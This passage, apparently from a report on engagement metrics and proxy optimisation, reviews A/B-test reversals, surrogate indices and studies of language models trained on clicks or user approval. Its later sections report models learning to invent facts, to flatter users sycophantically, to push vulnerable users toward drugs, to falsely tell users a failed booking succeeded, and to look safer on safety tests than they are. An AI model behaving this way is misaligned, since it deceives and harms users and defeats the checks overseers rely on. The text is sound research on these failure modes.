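The model depends on readers being able to tell in advance whether an item is worth reading, but real clickbait works partly because they can't. Immorlica and colleagues used data from the Twitter audit to test the model's prediction that items with more tricks also tend to have higher quality. They treated the anger of a tweet's author as the trick and the number of likes as quality, and found a weak positive correlation of 0.13 for tweets in the engagement-ranked feed. But likes are a form of engagement, and anger may attract them directly, so this is little evidence about quality.

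### Asking people instead

If clicks are a poor guide to what people want, a platform could rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those Twitter's algorithm chose. But they were less hostile mainly because fewer of them attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common, and fewer tweets came from people who disagreed with the reader.

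That may be a failure for a society that wants people to hear from their opponents, but readers got more of what they had asked for. There were also only about 20 tweets per person, so few polite ones from the other side may have been available. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

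The answers also depend on the question. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. On a five-point scale, most answers are 4 or 5, which makes it hard to separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose the question that gives the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

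Few people answer surveys, so platforms predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers. At that correlation, a post predicted to rate one standard deviation above the mean will, on average, rate only 0.2 standard deviations above it. Platforms have far more clicks than survey answers, though clicks may be a worse measure of what people want.

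Survey answers can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook's ranking included predictions of whether people would find a political post "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. A platform may not have to give up much engagement to make its feed less hostile. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts lower in people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts.

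Facebook has since built survey answers into its short-video feed. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen viewers rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. Meta adjusts the answers to account for who sees the survey and who responds, then uses them to train an additional layer for its main ranking model. Because viewers are chosen at random, the answers do not come only from people who like to click buttons. But each rating covers a single video, so a viewer could give every video a 5 and still wish an hour later that they had stopped sooner.

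## How often do short-term gains turn into long-term losses?

Facebook's notification filter and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos both looked like mistakes at first and like improvements later. For their August 2026 paper, Sigerson and colleagues held a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts did not think such reversals were a common problem. They expected a change that helps a metric in a typical test to still help it months later, though perhaps by a different amount.

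These experts have seen far more tests than companies publish, so their opinion is valuable. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on the question. Most of it comes from a few companies' studies of their own tests.

### Early and late results compared

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,098 test versions from experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The predicted and measured effects led to the same conclusion (better, worse or no significant difference) about 95% of the time. No version that the early prediction supported launching was significantly worse over the full 63 days.

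The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the versions had no significant effect over the two months. Someone who ignored the data and always answered "no difference" would have been right 79% of the time. The early predictions identified only 65% of the versions that were significantly better over two months. (The published figures also don't quite fit together. The predictions found no significant effect for 86.5% of versions, and two sets of verdicts that differ by 7.5 points on this can agree at most 92.5% of the time.)

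The 63-day measure is also an average that includes the first 14 days. Suppose a change raises daily viewing by 2 minutes for 14 days, then lowers it by half a minute for the next 49. The net gain is 28 − 24.5 = 3.5 minutes, so the average is still positive even though the change has been reducing viewing for seven weeks.

At Microsoft, Kohavi and colleagues (2012) looked for reversals caused by novelty, when people try a feature because it is new, or primacy, when they need time to get used to it. They found no experiment in which either effect turned a significant result into a significant result in the opposite direction. Significant results more often grew in the same direction. But reversals can have other causes, such as people gradually losing trust in a search engine.

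Kohavi and colleagues also explain why teams see reversals that aren't there. If a change has no effect, its measured effect after one day still has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of results after 21 days. A team that sees a bad first day followed by better ones may conclude that users are learning to like the feature. The paper charts such a trend from a test in which both groups had the same version.

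In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) built a proxy from about 300 tests of a Google recommendation system and checked it on more than 500 later ones. In those later tests, the proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term number of daily users, and in their other analyses this happened in under 1% of tests. But their "long-term" result was the average for the last week of a 30-day test, which is too early to catch a reversal that takes months.

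### Where reversals do happen

Workshop participants said reversals were more common after changes to the quality or relevance of content, as in the Facebook and YouTube cases. They also named "hyper monetization" in games, where a company gets more money from its players until too many leave. Sigerson and colleagues list no public example of this. The remaining exception was a type of pricing test.

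Le and Deng (2023), in *The Price is Right*, explain the pricing problem with an example from Airbnb. One pricing method always charges $100 a night. Another charges $150 for early bookings and $100 for later ones. After three weeks, the first method has sold three bookings and the second has sold one, so the second seems to have halved revenue ($150 against $300). By the date of the stay, the first has sold one more booking and the second three more, all at $100, which puts the second ahead by 12.5% ($450 against $400). In a real Airbnb experiment that began in December 2021, the new pricing method's revenue results similarly improved as check-in dates approached.

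At Airbnb, a short-term gain can turn into a long-term loss even if nobody's opinion of the company changes, because the test ends before the sales do. The company can avoid this error by waiting until the night being booked has passed before measuring the result. There is no such date after which a job seeker's trust in a sender stops changing.

### Effects that grow or fade

Effects change size more often than direction. Participants agreed that novelty effects are common, but disagreed about how often they would change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data.

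Retention is especially slow to respond. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a test will show about 15% of it after one week and 28% after two.

The effects of advertising can take even longer to appear. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 21-month experiment that varied the number of ads almost 35 million listeners heard on Pandora, an internet radio service. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a month-long experiment would have shown, according to a seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019). In another Pandora experiment, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise.

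A short-term gain can turn into a loss if a harmful effect grows, even when its direction stays the same. Suppose extra ads raise revenue per hour of listening by 10% and reduce listening by 4% in the first month. Total revenue rises by 5.6% (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). If the fall in listening eventually triples to 12%, total revenue is 3.2% lower than it was before the extra ads (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968). A team that knew only that the ads reduced listening, and not by how much, would have had no reason to expect the loss.

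Some changes also have effects after they end. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave a group of Microsoft users a very bad experience. Three months later, the group's activity had still not fully recovered.

More recently, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used results from the first 20 days of 196 experiments at DoorDash, the delivery company, to predict effects on day 55. The effects were generally much steadier than the metrics, which supports the workshop's view. But the two followed different trends, so a company can't safely predict the effect of a change from its customers' normal behavior.

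### How many reversals would tests miss?

The Microsoft and Google teams counted a reversal only when the short-term and long-term results were both statistically significant and in opposite directions, which can miss real reversals. Suppose 20 of 200 changes help at first and do harm later. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting the early gain and, independently, a 20% chance of detecting the later loss, the company will detect only about three of the 20 reversals.

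The chance may be even lower than 20%. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, writes that the vast majority of changes to digital products affect retention too little to detect except in very large experiments. He also examined 50 versions from 15 Netflix tests. About 60% of them had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had one on plays, even though a typical test had 5 million people per version. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, ran eight tests of common website designs, with a median of 2.4 million users each. They still could not measure effects on revenue or purchase rates precisely enough in a practical time, so they had to use measures such as clicks instead.

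Another approach is to estimate how often a proxy gets the direction right, whether or not the results are significant. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give a formula for this:

P(same sign) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Here ρ is the correlation between a change's measured effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-term outcome. The formula assumes that both effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero. In 307 tests of a Google recommendation system, the best proxy had a ρ of about 0.30. It would therefore predict the direction of the long-term effect correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

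Many of the other 40% will be changes that make almost no difference in the long run, so the errors may do little harm. But a proxy can often move in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome without ever producing a significant reversal.

Agreement on whether to launch a change is also a weaker standard than agreement on the size of the gain. If an early test shows a gain of 0.3% and the true long-run gain is 3%, the company launches the change either way, so the early result counts as correct. Sigerson and colleagues note that participants mostly judged proxies by this weaker standard. It is enough for a company that only has to choose between two versions, but not for one that has to weigh the gain against a cost.

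### What the long tests leave out

Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months, and companies do not choose at random which ones to extend. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually end ordinary tests early if the effects are very large, and reserve long-term holdouts for the most important changes.

Bad early results are especially likely to end a test. Kohavi and colleagues say there is little value in extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. Stopping early protects users from bad changes, but it may also prevent companies from discovering some slow successes like Facebook's notification filter. After a very good early result, a company may give the change to everybody, which leaves no control group for detecting a later loss.

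The long-run outcomes in these studies are usually ones that matter to the platform, such as retention, revenue or viewing. These measures make sense for Sigerson and colleagues, who set out to help platforms with "long-term business outcomes". But a retention measure counts a job seeker who finds work and leaves as a loss, and one who stays subscribed for a year without useful help as a success. Even perfect agreement between early and late retention would not show which clients had benefited.

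### A notification every seven days

Past tests may also be a poor guide because teams did not design most of the changes to raise the proxy. One workshop participant gave an example of what can happen when they do. Suppose changes that raised seven-day engagement in past experiments usually raised 60-day engagement too, because they made the product better. A team then tries to raise seven-day engagement directly by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

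The notification gets people to open the app on day 7, which raises the metric without making the app any better. On day 60, four days after the most recent notification, people may be no more likely to open the app than before. In the old data, day 7 use did correlate with day 60 use, but that correlation came from changes that worked in a different way.

Zito and colleagues explicitly assume that future tests will resemble past ones, and they refit their proxy every five to six months in case this stops being true. They also compared 70 metrics and found that the ones that changed most easily in short tests tended to track the long-term number of users less well. A team under pressure to show results will prefer a metric that is easy to move.

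### What gets published

Workshop participants thought the public literature exaggerates how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a more interesting story. The eight website tests by Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues show how much selection can distort published results. They tested designs, such as rounded buttons, that had all done well in earlier tests. Every effect was substantially smaller than claimed. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. The researchers think many of the earlier tests were too small, so luck often exaggerated the results that looked impressive enough to share. Luck may also exaggerate a striking reversal from a single test.

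Companies can also influence what researchers publish. Pandora let researchers present the results of *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* on the understanding that they would not discuss the policy implications for the company. Airbnb had the right to review a paper by Fradkin and Holtz before publication and remove confidential information. Neither arrangement is evidence that a company hid a reversal, but a company has little to gain from publishing a test in which its product drove customers away. We can't tell whether this bias is stronger than the preference for surprising stories.

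### What this means for a system that optimises replies

Most of these studies compare a metric with its own later value or with another measure of activity. If version B of the coaching email kept its lead in replies for a year, such a comparison would show no reversal, even though B drew fewer useful replies from the start. The rarity of reversals is therefore not evidence that extra replies are useful.

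The evidence is more reassuring about the kinds of changes platforms usually test. If the service finds a better time of day to send its emails, a clear gain in replies will probably still be a gain some months later. Large gains may be safer than small ones. In the model behind Google's formula, with a ρ of 0.30, a change whose measured effect is two standard deviations above average has a 74% chance of a positive long-run effect.

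That calculation holds only if the change comes from the same population as the past tests. A system that chooses among thousands of subject lines by how many replies they get will favour any that raise replies in ways past changes rarely did, just as the seven-day notification raised engagement in an unusual way. Subject lines are also content, and content quality is one of the areas where the workshop participants expected reversals.

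More data will not necessarily help. In Chou's simulations, a team launches a change if it significantly improves the proxy. With his settings and a correlation of 0.8 between effects on the proxy and effects on the long-term outcome, a change that does nothing for the outcome has about a 28% chance of passing when each version goes to 1,000 people, and about 45% when each goes to 20,000. A larger test detects smaller effects on the proxy, including those that bring no long-term benefit.

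Sigerson and colleagues did not cover the combined effect of the many changes an optimiser makes. If 50 changes each reduce retention by 0.05%, the people running the service are unlikely to notice any one of them, but together they reduce retention by about 2.5%. A bandit also keeps learning, so the emails it sends in its sixth month may be quite different from the ones it sent during a two-week test.

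## What happens when a language model writes the messages?

A bandit can only choose among messages that somebody has already written. It could choose version B of the coaching email because somebody at the service had thought of the subject line "Re: your application". A language model that learns from replies can write new subject lines, openings and claims, including tricks that nobody on the team proposed or would have approved.

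### How a model learns to write for a response

Training usually repeats three steps. The model first writes several candidate messages for the same purpose (*sampling*). Each candidate then gets a score (*scoring*). Real recipients could supply the scores, but sending every draft to enough people takes too long, so developers usually train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how people would respond. Finally, the training program adjusts the writing model to make high-scoring messages more likely and low-scoring ones less likely (*updating*). The next round starts from the adjusted model.

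Whether the service retrains the model makes a large difference. Suppose 1% of a model's drafts falsely imply that an employer has written back, and these drafts always get more replies than honest ones. Software that samples two drafts and sends the one that would get more replies will send a misleading email about 2% of the time, however long it runs. If the service also retrains the model after each round to imitate the drafts it sent, and the imitation is perfect, a misleading share of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)² in the next round, which is the chance that at least one of two drafts misleads.

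| Rounds of training | Misleading drafts |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 14.9% |
| 6 | 47.4% |
| 8 | 92.4% |

Real training is less exact, and developers often penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point, which slows this growth.

### Notifications on Kuaishou

Kuaishou's staff can write only a few thousand notifications a day, so the company uses language models to write more. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PushGen*, describe how its system works:

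1. One model turns a video's frames and speech into a detailed description.
2. A second model uses the description to write several notifications in set styles, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. It learned from more than 70,000 past notifications.
3. A reward model compares the candidates and predicts which would get the higher click-through rate. Kuaishou sends the winner if it beats the existing notification.

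The reward model learned from A/B tests in which small groups of users got different notifications for the same video, so a popular creator or a better video could not explain the difference in clicks. In offline tests, it picked the more-clicked notification 74% of the time.

In a live test, the new notifications had a 14.08% higher click-through rate than the machine-written ones they replaced, while the number of daily users rose by 0.067%. The first figure covers only the replaced notifications, and the second covers all users. Even so, clicks rose much more than use of the app, as in Kuaishou's earlier tests.

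The second model's training examples offer some protection against clickbait. Kuaishou kept only past notifications for which more than half of the views were long and under 1% of the feedback was strongly negative. But the reward model that picks the winning message is based only on clicks.

Bie and colleagues also tried training the second model directly on the reward model's scores. People are much more likely to click on a notification that contains a celebrity's name or a specific number, and the researchers warn that training can amplify this preference until the model adds such details whether or not they are true. They considered invented facts unacceptable and held this kind of training back, though Kuaishou still used the reward model to choose between drafts. They do not report how often the model made things up.

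Kuaishou's later system, *PushDualGen* (2026), uses one model both to choose the video and to write the notification, and serves nearly a billion users.

### How much more response a model can get

Better wording sometimes brings only a small gain. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) contrasts the 14% at Kuaishou with 1.8% at DoorDash, which had already optimised much of its system.

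*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta took the step that Kuaishou held back from and trained a model to suggest ad text that a reward model predicted would get more clicks. Meta tested it for ten weeks with 34,849 US advertisers. The click-through rate was about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. That is a relative gain of 6.7%, with an uncertainty range from under 1% to about 13%.

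Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, but they do not report whether purchases rose or whether the ads became less accurate. Advertisers must select each text before it runs, so they can reject false claims about their products, but they have less reason to reject flattering exaggerations.

A conversation gives a model more room to persuade than a line of ad text does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. 2,888 people had a text conversation with the model or a canvasser, or a chat about something unrelated. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

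The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, but nobody had trained it on donations. A charity could therefore get a much larger response before it optimised anything. But the participants were paid volunteers giving away money from the study. When the researchers gave them another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

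In related experiments on political attitudes, the number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. If job seekers respond to email in the same way, a model that learns from replies could get more replies by adding claims and lose few by making up some of those claims.

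### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less truthful. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all characters played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model to imitate the winning versions and, in one variant, also to predict the audience's comments.

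They tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used another language model to look for problems. The table shows the results for the variant that learned from comments. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Problem | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
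| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful. Even so, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone though the product description did not mention silicone, and another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

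Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The rise for Llama in sales is about three extra pitches out of 1,024. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look steeper by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training run. In the run with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, so training for engagement does not always make a model less truthful.

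El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of a life story. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric increased again, while election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

A simulated audience is itself a proxy. El and Zou's simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not penalise a pitch for inventing a silicone case, whereas a real buyer could return the product and leave a bad review. El and Zou also checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain carried over to human readers, but they bought nothing, and the test doesn't show whether they preferred those descriptions because of false claims.

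Simulated readers can also misjudge simple effects. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used a language model to predict click-through rates for headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on real readers. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the real rate by about 0.12 percentage points, but the model predicted a fall of 0.045 points, less than half as much.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trained a more realistic simulator on the likes, shares, dislikes and comments of 2.5 million real users. But even a perfect simulator of this kind would predict only engagement, not whether an item helped anyone.

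### Different answers for susceptible users

The models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated approval singled out vulnerable users even when these were 2% of the total. In a setting like therapy, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs, while others rewarded sound advice. Williams and Carroll measured the model's behaviour separately for the two groups. They also showed it conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character. The model encouraged the harmful behaviour when the description suggested a gullible or dependent person, and gave appropriate advice when it suggested an independent one. The targeting persisted in a version that did not tell the model which users were gullible.

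In another setting, the model tried to book travel for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and Carroll tried two main remedies:

- They mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
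- They used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model learned a subtler trick. Instead of lying about the error, it discouraged users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The manipulative models often scored the same as the originals on public tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all.

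The study used only simulated users, and Williams and Carroll instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. They argue that the danger is real even if only a small minority of people give feedback this way. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show how large that minority is.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

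The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Hypothetically, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If ratings have 10% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 7.2. At 30%, the flattering one wins by 7.6 to 7.1.

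OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. Most automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was not an independent check on the new reward. A model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would probably do well on both the reward and the test. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

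This is strong evidence that favourable user responses can accompany behaviour that a company considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, changed several things at once, and has not published a comparison with a model trained without the ratings.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has published a comparison of that kind for its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can react to a reply with a heart, which they do about once per 1,000 replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. The rest of the reward covered helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million messages from real users.

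| | No weight | Moderate weight | Strong weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a good conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The strongly trained model learned to say goodbye too early, and sometimes in every reply. Per 100,000 replies, it got about 28 extra hearts and produced about 2,080 extra replies containing "bye".

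Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, the average score from the model that predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real heart rate. The model also correctly predicted that the new versions would earn more hearts, but its scores did not indicate that they would be less helpful.

Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version, which lost less helpfulness and did not repeat its goodbyes. The helpfulness scores are predictions of what paid raters would prefer, so they don't directly measure how much worse off users were.

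### Engagement gains without visible harm

Training for engagement can also improve other qualities. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta released eight versions and tested each for a week against the previous one. Seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much their users engaged with them.

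Over the first several versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. By the last version, the model also refused fewer harmless requests and lectured users less. One reason may be that most of the reward came from paid raters' preferences, not from users' reactions. The raters also marked and rewrote replies that broke a character's instructions. Nie and colleagues found user reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward. In the end, they used only predictions of whether someone would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and they used these to help select training examples.

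Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Yet people who used the characters used them 2.9% less, and the number of replies with emojis had risen sharply. The team changed its instructions to raters and its mix of training data, and engagement rose again with the next versions.

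Meta could catch this failure with an A/B test because engagement itself stopped improving, but the same test would not have caught a model like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which people seemed to like. Nie and colleagues did not measure users' wellbeing, so they cannot tell whether people who chatted more benefited from the company or were chatting instead of calling a friend.

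## How can a proxy be tested before it is optimised?

The coaching service cannot conclude that reply rate is safe to optimise just because sign reversals may be rare in companies' past tests. The easiest check, which needs no data, is for staff to try to think of an obviously bad change that would raise the metric. Kohavi and colleagues recommend avoiding any OEC that a team can easily improve "by doing something clearly 'wrong' from a business perspective". Their example is the Bing bug, which raised queries and revenue by spoiling the search results.

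Reply rate fails the test within minutes. The service could remove the unsubscribe link, so that people have to reply to stop the emails. It could leave out basic facts, such as whether the coaching is free, so that people have to ask. It could also stop writing to people who seldom answer, which would raise the rate without producing any more replies.

Other metrics do better, but few pass completely. A false promise of a job interview would increase the number of booked sessions. Even the number of sessions that clients say they were glad they had would rise if coaches asked for the rating during the call. These flaws matter only if the system can make the bad change. Software that only chooses when to send an email can't remove the unsubscribe link, but a language model that writes the whole email might.

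Failing to think of a bad change that the proxy would reward is weak evidence that there isn't one. For example, few people would have guessed that rewarding Meta's chatbot for heart reactions would teach it to say goodbye too early.

### What makes a surrogate valid

A *surrogate* is a short-term measure used to estimate an effect on a later outcome. Under the usual definition, a surrogate is valid if the change being tested affects the outcome only through it. For replies to be a valid surrogate at the coaching service, a new subject line could alter who replies but could not affect recipients in any other way.

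Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, uses a version of this condition that a team can check if it has some data on the outcome:

E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

Here Y is the outcome, T is the version someone received, S is the surrogate and X is whatever the team knew about the person beforehand. The equation means that once we know whether somebody replied, knowing which email they got should not change our estimate of how well they did. The two versions of the coaching email clearly violate it:

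| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reply | 4% | 9% |
| Useful replies, among people who reply | 75% | 15% |
| Useful replies, among everyone | 3% | 1.35% |

Under both versions, people who reply do better than people who don't, because only those who reply can get a session. Version B increases replies, but fewer people benefit, which is an example of the surrogate paradox. The service could discover this by sending each version to 1,000 people and following up on the 130 or so replies.

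A surrogate can also meet one of the two definitions of validity but not the other. Chen gives an example in which a change works entirely through the surrogate, but a hidden factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose a job seeker's interest in coaching equals their motivation, plus 1 if they receive a new email. The eventual benefit equals interest plus motivation, so the email raises the benefit by exactly 1.

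Two people can both have an interest of 5 when only one of them got the email. The one who got it has a motivation of 4 and a benefit of 9, while the other has a motivation of 5 and a benefit of 10. Comparing people with equal interest therefore makes the email look harmful. An analyst who ignored the email and predicted benefit from interest alone would instead overestimate the email's effect. If motivation has a standard deviation of 1 and half the people get the email, each extra point of interest goes with 1.8 extra points of benefit, so the analyst would estimate the email's effect at 1.8 instead of 1.

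### The surrogate index

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the *surrogate index*, which combines one or more short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. It works in three steps:

1. In data that include both the short-term measures and the outcome, estimate m(s, x), the average outcome of people with short-term measures s and background x.
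2. In the new experiment, use m to predict each person's outcome from their short-term measures.
3. Subtract the average prediction in one group from the average prediction in the other.

In symbols, the estimated effect of B compared with A is:

mean of m(S, X) under B − mean of m(S, X) under A

Suppose the coaching service follows up on all 13,000 replies from its 200,000 emails and finds that 4,350 of them, or 33.5%, were useful. If the index uses only whether someone replied, it predicts useful replies from 4% × 33.5% = 1.34% of people under A and 9% × 33.5% = 3.01% under B. It therefore estimates that B raises the rate of useful replies by 1.67 percentage points, when B actually lowers it by 1.65. The estimate is wrong even though the data come from the same experiment and contain no errors, because the index gives every reply the same value, whichever email produced it.

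To interpret the index as an estimate of a long-term effect, a team needs three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: no unmeasured factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Motivation is such a factor if motivated people reply more and also find more jobs.
- *Full mediation*: the change has no effect on the outcome except through the surrogate. Version B breaks this assumption if it makes people distrust later emails.
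- *Comparability*: the surrogate predicts the outcome equally well in the old data and the new experiment. A record of replies to honest emails is not comparable with replies to "Re: your application".

Many experts at the workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues doubted that these assumptions held on their platforms. Free time, for example, affects how much someone uses an app both this week and next year, and no list of background variables is likely to capture it fully. Full mediation is especially doubtful for a permanent change, because the change continues to affect people after the short test has ended. For example, a job seeker's reaction to the first misleading email can't reflect the full effect of the next nine.

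The index can also look more certain than it should, because its margin of error reflects chance variation but not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. This margin is often much narrower than the one for the long-term metric.

### What Pandora's experiment showed

A long randomised experiment can show how far such assumptions mislead. Goli and colleagues used Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment to compare the measured long-term effects with estimates from observational methods, which look for patterns in ordinary records without using the random assignment. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the comparison covered several of these methods, including some that used many background variables and some that followed the same listeners over time. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

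A wrong sign could arise because a person who listens all day hears more ads than one who listens for ten minutes, so ads may appear to increase listening. The methods that Goli and colleagues tested try to correct for this sort of problem, so their failure is more worrying than a failure of simple correlations would be. However, the evidence comes from one company and one kind of change.

A biased index can still lead to good decisions. Participants from two organisations told Sigerson and colleagues that effects on their observational indices correlated highly with long-term effects in A/B tests. But most companies have so few long experiments that this check could easily miss a serious problem.

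### Using some of the real outcomes

Sometimes a team can learn the real outcome for part of the experiment, because some results arrive early or because it can afford to check only some people. Chen compared seven ways of estimating an effect in this situation. One was the surrogate index. Another, PPI++, is a form of prediction-powered inference, which uses the known outcomes to correct the predictions:

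estimate = measured effect in the checked group + λ × (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect in the checked group)

The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose the coaching service follows up on a random fifth of recipients and, by chance, A's reply rate in that fifth is 3.8% instead of 4%. The measured effect there is 1.35% − 2.85% = −1.50 points. The index, refitted to these people, predicts an effect of +1.71 points for them and +1.64 for all recipients. The best λ here is about 1, which gives a corrected estimate of −1.50 + (1.64 − 1.71) = −1.57, closer to the true −1.65. Both predictions have the wrong sign, but the method uses only the difference between them, which shows how unusual the checked group was.

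Chen's simulations included 10,000 people, and the outcome was known for a fifth of them. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

| Share of the effect that bypassed the surrogate | Surrogate index | PPI++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
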